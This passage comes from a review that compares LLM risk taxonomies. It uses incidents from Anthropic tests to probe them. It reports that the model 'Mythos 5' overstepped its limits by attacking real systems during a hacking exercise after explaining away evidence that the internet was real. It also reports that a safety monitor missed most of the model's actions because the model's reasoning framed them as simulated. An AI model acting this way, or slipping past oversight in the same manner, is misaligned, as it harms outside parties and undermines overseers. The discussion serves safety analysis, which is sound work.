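| Toolchain | The test environment was open to the internet | Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents |
| Input | The prompt wrongly ruled out internet access and did not define which systems were permitted targets | A reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came last, and in 40% if it came three turns earlier |
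| Language model | Mythos 5 explained away evidence that the internet was real | More training on tasks where the right response is to stop lowered its average score for biased reasoning from about 4.1 to 2.8 on a 10-point scale |
| Output | No safeguard blocked harmful actions | Classifiers from Anthropic's released models flagged over 40% of turns in each of three incidents, and one flag ends a session |

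Any of the four corrections might have prevented the upload, though some were more likely to than others. Anthropic leaves the classifiers off in these tests because they also block legitimate hacking exercises. Isolation looks like the most reliable remedy, but it would not have changed the model's behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, where it had internet access by design rather than through a misconfiguration.

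No category in the survey fits the model's fault well. The closest is "pursuit of consistency", a source of hallucination in which a model builds on its own earlier mistakes. A few turns of the model's own activity were enough to weaken the reminder's effect, which suggests something similar. But Cui and colleagues were describing false statements, and the harm here came from actions.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

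Researchers have begun to automate this kind of diagnosis for multi-agent systems. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the usual definition of a decisive error. A step in a failed run is a decisive error if the run succeeds when that step's action is corrected and the run continues from there. Several steps may meet this definition, so researchers by convention look for the earliest, which may occur long before the visible symptom.

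A diagnostic program reads the record of a failed run and names a step as the cause. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes two scores. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the program names the right step. Agent accuracy requires the program to name only the right agent, which is easier because one agent may take many steps. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) adds a score that counts an answer as correct if it falls within a fixed number of steps of the right one.

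The best-known accuracy figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who introduced a set of labelled failures in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). The best results were 53.5% for identifying the agent that caused the failure and 14.2% for identifying the step. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that researchers still use 184 failed runs from two agent systems as a test, and that the agents ran on GPT-4o. That model is now old, and current agents and diagnostic programs may give different results. *DCFA* (2026) reports that existing methods often give shallow explanations and do worse as the record gets longer. The record of the Mythos 5 incident has almost 1,900 actions.

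Knowing the agent is roughly comparable to knowing the module, so the 2025 figures suggest that identifying the module is much easier than answering the more precise question. Nobody in these experiments used the survey's list, so the figures do not show whether it would help.

The Anthropic incidents also don't fit the definition well. The misconfiguration existed before the model's first action, so a program that must choose a step from the record can't identify it. A correction also doesn't always have the same result. Another model, an internal research model, stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. A single replay could therefore easily have misled an investigator. Measuring how much a correction changes the probability of failure would be safer, but it requires many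 replays.

### The objection from system safety

Some safety engineers would object to searching for a faulty part. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that accidents in complex systems often arise from interactions between parts that each work as designed. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they probably produced a brief signal that the software mistook for a landing, so it shut off the engines. The legs and the software had both done what their designers specified. On this view, investigators should ask what limits the whole system was supposed to stay within and why nothing kept it there.

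In the Anthropic tests, one such limit was that a model told to attack computers must not be able to reach real ones. Anthropic attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company knew about the connection, but checking every route to the internet before the tests could have revealed it. The label "toolchain" correctly describes where the connection was, but doesn't cover the lack of agreement about who would check it.

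Decisions about the model's training also contributed. Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 on early forms of the exercises that reward a model for stopping. It released a version trained without them, partly because employees found that version more usable, and it now considers leaving them out a mistake.

Cui and colleagues partly address this by letting one risk belong to several modules, as in their privacy example. The four rows of faults above fit that approach, but the rows do not describe how a fault in one module affects another, which mattered a great deal in these incidents. Anthropic later tested a monitor that checks records of a model's activity for dangerous behaviour. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions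 and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A developer who tested the monitor only on models that described their situation correctly would probably have missed this weakness.

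## How the taxonomy compares with others

Sorting risks by system module is one choice among many. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 74 documents that classify AI risks. These documents sort the risks by different rules, partly because they are written for different readers.

### What other taxonomies sort by

Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published the most cited of these documents, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, in 2021, and a revised version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, in 2022. They sort 21 risks into six areas by the harm to people and society: discrimination and hate speech, leaks of private or dangerous information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from the way people relate to chatbots, and social and environmental damage. Sorting by harm suits researchers and policymakers, who need to know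 who gets hurt. It can also include harms that no faulty part causes, such as the loss of jobs to a model that works well. But a developer can't tell from the category "misinformation" whether to clean the training data or replace a search tool.

*Trustworthy LLMs* (Liu et al., 2023) starts from the properties that a trustworthy model should have. Its seven categories are reliability, safety, fairness, resistance to misuse, explainability and reasoning, adherence to social norms, and robustness, with 29 subcategories. The list is meant for people who evaluate models before release, and Liu and colleagues ran tests for eight of the subcategories. These tests measure only the model, so a model can do well on all of them even if another part of the system, such as a cache, is faulty.

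The MIT repository has two taxonomies, intended for policymakers, auditors, developers and researchers. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by their effects, into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the result is intended, and whether it occurs before or after deployment, but not which part of the system fails. Slattery and colleagues use two entries from Cui and colleagues to illustrate unclear cases. It is unclear from the entry on the development toolchain whether a human or an AI system would exploit it, and from the entry on external tools whether anyone intends the harm. Both entries identify a part of the system but nobody responsible. When the repository codes a risk as "AI, unintentional, post-deployment", the missing information is the part of the system involved.

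IBM's AI Risk Atlas is the taxonomy most similar to the survey's. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes it as sorting risks by where they originate, with groups for training data, inference (the use of the trained model), output, non-technical risks and agentic risks. The first three correspond roughly to the survey's language model, input and output modules. IBM has no separate group for the underlying software and hardware, and the survey has none for agents or non-technical risks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes IBM's groups as stages in a system's life and argues that this arrangement fits the way developers work but makes it harder to check a system against regulations, which are usually organized by type of harm. The paper's own taxonomy, written for the auditing firm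 Eticas, has 70 entries sorted by what can go wrong.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that catalogues common software weaknesses, publishes lists for security engineers. Its 2025 list for LLM applications has ten entries, including prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, supply-chain flaws and excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than its task needs. A companion list for agents covers weaknesses such as tool misuse and poisoning of an agent's memory. These lists are short and practical, but they have no entry for social bias or job losses, which are not security weaknesses.

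### One leaked email address under each taxonomy

The survey's own example, a chatbot that reveals somebody's email address, lands in a different place on each list.

| Taxonomy | Where the leak belongs | What the entry identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Information hazards: leaking sensitive information | The harm to the person |
| Liu and colleagues | Safety: privacy violation | The property the model lacks |
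| Slattery and colleagues, by domain | Privacy and security: compromise of privacy | The area of harm |
| Slattery and colleagues, by cause | AI, unintentional, post-deployment if the model repeats training data unprompted; human, intentional, post-deployment if an attacker coaxes it out | Who acted, and when |
| IBM's AI Risk Atlas | Output: revealing personal information | The stage at which the leak appears |
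| OWASP's list for LLM applications | Sensitive information disclosure, and prompt injection if an attacker's prompt caused it | The weakness to close |
| Galdon Clavell and colleagues | Sensitive information leakage, with four possible mechanisms | What to test |
| Cui and colleagues | Input, language model or toolchain module, depending on the source; also harmful content in the output module | Where to look for the fault |

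IBM's row is surprising because its atlas is supposed to sort risks by origin, yet the entry that Galdon Clavell and colleagues match to this leak is in the output group, where the leak becomes visible. The survey has a similar double entry, but it also points developers to three earlier places.

The row for cause splits in two because the symptom doesn't show who is responsible. The literature shows the same uncertainty. Slattery and colleagues attribute 60% of the privacy risks in the repository to AI systems, 26% to humans and 14% to neither or to a mixture. They attribute 87% of the false information risks to AI systems, and take the lower figure for privacy as a sign that writers on privacy agree less about who causes the problem. This gives some support to the survey's argument that "privacy leakage" is too broad to guide a repair.

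### Whether the survey covers more risks

Cui and colleagues claim that their taxonomy covers risks more comprehensively than earlier ones. One way to check this is to use the repository, for which Slattery and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents and recorded which of the 24 subdomains each document covers. The median document covers eight subdomains.

The survey also covers eight:

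- unfair discrimination and misrepresentation
- exposure to toxic content
- compromise of privacy
- security vulnerabilities and attacks
- false or misleading information
- cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm
- fraud, scams and targeted manipulation
- economic and cultural devaluation of human effort

The last of these is presumably included because the survey mentions copyright violation, though the survey doesn't discuss how AI affects the value of creative work more generally.

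| Taxonomy | Subdomains covered | Security vulnerabilities | Inequality and worse jobs | Environmental harm | Misaligned goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues (2022) | 13 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues | 12 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cui and colleagues | 8 | Yes | No | No | No |
| IBM's AI Risk Atlas (2025) | 16 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The general claim fails on this count. Weidinger and colleagues cover every one of the survey's eight subdomains except security, and six that the survey lacks. *Trustworthy LLMs*, by Liu and colleagues, covers all eight and four more. This counts especially against the claim because Cui and colleagues cite that paper as one of four examples of the older, output-based approach. The survey does cover more subdomains than some other lists from 2023, such as *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models*, which has six,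 and *SafetyBench*, which has four.

The measure is somewhat unfair to the survey. Slattery and colleagues adapted their domain taxonomy from the one Weidinger and colleagues published in 2022, so the earlier taxonomy was likely to score well. The repository also puts all security vulnerabilities into one subdomain, which covers at least five of the survey's twelve risks: adversarial prompts, model attacks, and the three toolchain risks. A security engineer drawing up the 24 subdomains would probably have split these up and merged some of the social harms, and the survey would have scored much better.

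The coding involves judgment. Slattery and colleagues did not code the survey as covering overreliance on AI, although it warns that students who rely on chatbots may lose the ability to think independently, and that bad advice may harm patients. They acknowledge that they did not extract and code every risk twice, and that nobody has tested whether outsiders would sort risks the same way. But even with two or three more subdomains, the survey would cover fewer than either Liu or Weidinger.

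The survey's narrower claim, that the toolchain is neglected, is much better supported here too. Only 34% of the repository's documents mention security vulnerabilities of any kind. Liu and colleagues' paper is one of them, but the repository cites it for attacks on the model and malicious prompts, not for flaws in development software or hardware.

The survey omits some risks largely because it sorts them by system module. When a company replaces its clerks with a chatbot that works perfectly, no module has failed, so the taxonomy has no place for the job losses. Cui and colleagues mention jobs only at the end of a paragraph on future work, where they advise governments and organisations to invest in retraining. They discuss energy use as the target of attacks that overload a system, but not as an environmental harm. In a later paper, from 2023, Weidinger and colleagues distinguish three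 layers at which harm arises. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) summarises these as the system's technical capability, people's interaction with it, and its effect on the wider world. The survey's four modules lie almost entirely within the technical layer.

How much the missing social categories matter depends on what a reader wants to prevent. Rao and colleagues compared the risks that developers describe, the risks in an earlier version of the MIT repository, and 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports. Governance failures, effects on society and threats to human agency together accounted for fewer than 15% of the incidents, while technical problems such as bias, safety issues and model limitations accounted for more than half. The missing categories may therefore not matter much to an engineer who wants to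 prevent the kinds of incidents that get reported. But news reports tend to cover sudden, identifiable events, so a slow decline in the quality of jobs may never appear in the database.

Cui et al.'s survey has entries for false answers, plagiarism and malware, but not for disinformation campaigns or mass surveillance. These omissions may matter more than gaps further from the survey's subject. Rao and colleagues found that malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents, and that developers and researchers both gave them too little attention.

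### Misaligned goals, dangerous capabilities and groups of agents

The repository lists none of the survey's risks under AI system safety, a domain that includes misaligned goals, dangerous capabilities and risks from several agents acting together. The survey touches on all three, though mostly as side issues.

Cui et al.'s taxonomy mentions reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores from a reward model at the expense of what people want. It treats this as an obstacle to reducing hallucination rather than as a separate risk. It covers dangerous capabilities only when people misuse them, as when criminals write ransomware with a chatbot's help. It discusses several models working together only as a remedy, in debates meant to improve factual accuracy.

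The survey comes closer to present concerns in a short passage on future work, which says that agents seem more vulnerable to some attacks, including jailbreaks, and that their mistakes have direct consequences because they act in the world. It recommends regular robustness tests and real-time detection of unusual behaviour. These points are sensible, but they come after the taxonomy and add no category to it. Claude Mythos 5's behaviour fits none of the survey's categories well, but it would belong in the repository's subdomain for AI systems that act against human goals.

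These omissions were not unusual in early 2024. The lists by Weidinger and colleagues (2022) and Liu and colleagues also lack all three subjects, and even now only 7% of the repository's documents discuss risks from multiple agents. Galdon Clavell and colleagues found the same delay in regulation. Every binding framework they examined dates from before agents were widely used or from when agents were just emerging. IBM and OWASP have since added agents to their lists, but Cui and colleagues have not revised theirs.

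### Where the survey has had influence

The survey has relatively few citations. It is not among the 20 most cited documents in Slattery and colleagues' collection, which they ranked using Google Scholar figures from 21 November 2025. The last document on that list had 122 citations, so the survey presumably had no more than that. The 2021 paper by Weidinger and colleagues was first with 1,106, and the one by Liu and colleagues was fifth with 318.

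Cui et al.'s survey has influenced the repository more than this suggests. The repository's account of security vulnerabilities cites the survey alone for flaws in development tools, risks from external tools and attacks on hardware. That subdomain's definition mentions "software development toolchains, and hardware", which suggests that the survey helped to shape it. The survey is also the only source cited for two causes of misinformation, which are randomness in word choice and fine-tuning that encourages a model to agree with its user. These entries required an account of where a fault begins, which most of the repository's other sources don't give.

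The repository borrows from the survey but places GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes code, differently. The repository includes Copilot in its paragraph on toolchain flaws, while the survey puts it under the output module, as a tool whose code may contain vulnerabilities that a careless programmer accepts. Either place is defensible, since the code is the output of one system and may become part of the toolchain of another.

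### Choosing a rule, and measuring what it lists

Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that no single taxonomy can serve every purpose, and the email example supports this. A regulator deciding whether somebody was wronged can start from the harm. Someone choosing between two models needs a property that both can be scored on, and an investigator assigning responsibility needs to know who acted and whether they meant to. Security engineers can use OWASP's lists to find known weaknesses before an attacker does. A developer who has to stop the leak needs to know where it started. The case for sorting by module is therefore strongest when something has already gone wrong and has to be repaired.

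People may also disagree about which risks on a list apply to them. In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) had a language model pick risks from IBM's atlas on behalf of different groups, such as surgeons, patients and nurses for a medical assistant. The simulated groups disagreed about 10 of 47 risks for the medical assistant and 20 of 30 for a fraud detection system. No real surgeons or patients took part, so the figures show only that the model's answers depend on the role it is given. Still, a list written for engineers, like the survey's, can easily omit risks that matter to the people who use the system or are affected by it.

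Galdon Clavell and colleagues make a more basic criticism of nearly all these lists, which is that they name risks without showing how to measure them. They criticise the MIT repository for keeping equivalent risks from different sources as separate entries, and for putting "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of diversity in development teams" side by side, although these are a mechanism, a harm and an organisational cause. They accept that a comprehensive review brings these problems with it. But an auditor has to know what to measure, and the repository is not intended to show how to measure any of its risks.

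Their alternative starts with a risk and lists the mechanisms by which it can occur. For each mechanism, they define a test that produces a number, and thresholds that convert the number into a severity from 0 to 5. The worst severity determines a grade from A to E. Their worked example is leaked email addresses, using published results for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 from DecodingTrust, a 2023 benchmark. The testers put an email address into the model's context and counted how often the model revealed it. The rate was 0% with no example to imitate, 51% after one example of a model disclosing such an address, and 84% after three. These rates correspond to severities of 1, 4 and 5, so the grade is E. Averaging the rates to 45% would have hidden that the model reliably protected the address only against an attacker who supplied no examples.

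The highest severity begins at a rate of 60% when a model reveals an address that someone entered into the conversation. The threshold drops to 30% when the model reproduces an address from its training data, because the person affected didn't know the model had it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the thresholds a first attempt. Eticas sells audits and has published its full procedure only for this risk, so outsiders can't yet check whether the method works as well for other risks.

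The criticism partly applies to the survey. Cui and colleagues list benchmarks, which a bare catalogue would not, but none of these covers the toolchain or is devoted to privacy, which the survey uses as its worked example. They cite DecodingTrust as evidence that language models leak private data but leave it out of their table of benchmarks.

The survey covers mechanisms better. It separates memorisation from association and gives remedies for both. A developer could use the measurement from Galdon Clavell and colleagues to find how often a model reproduces addresses, remove duplicates from the training data as the survey suggests, and measure again. Neither source provides a test for what happened to ChatGPT in March 2023, when some users saw other customers' data. The Eticas taxonomy names that mechanism "cross-customer data contamination", but the firm has not yet written a test for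 it.
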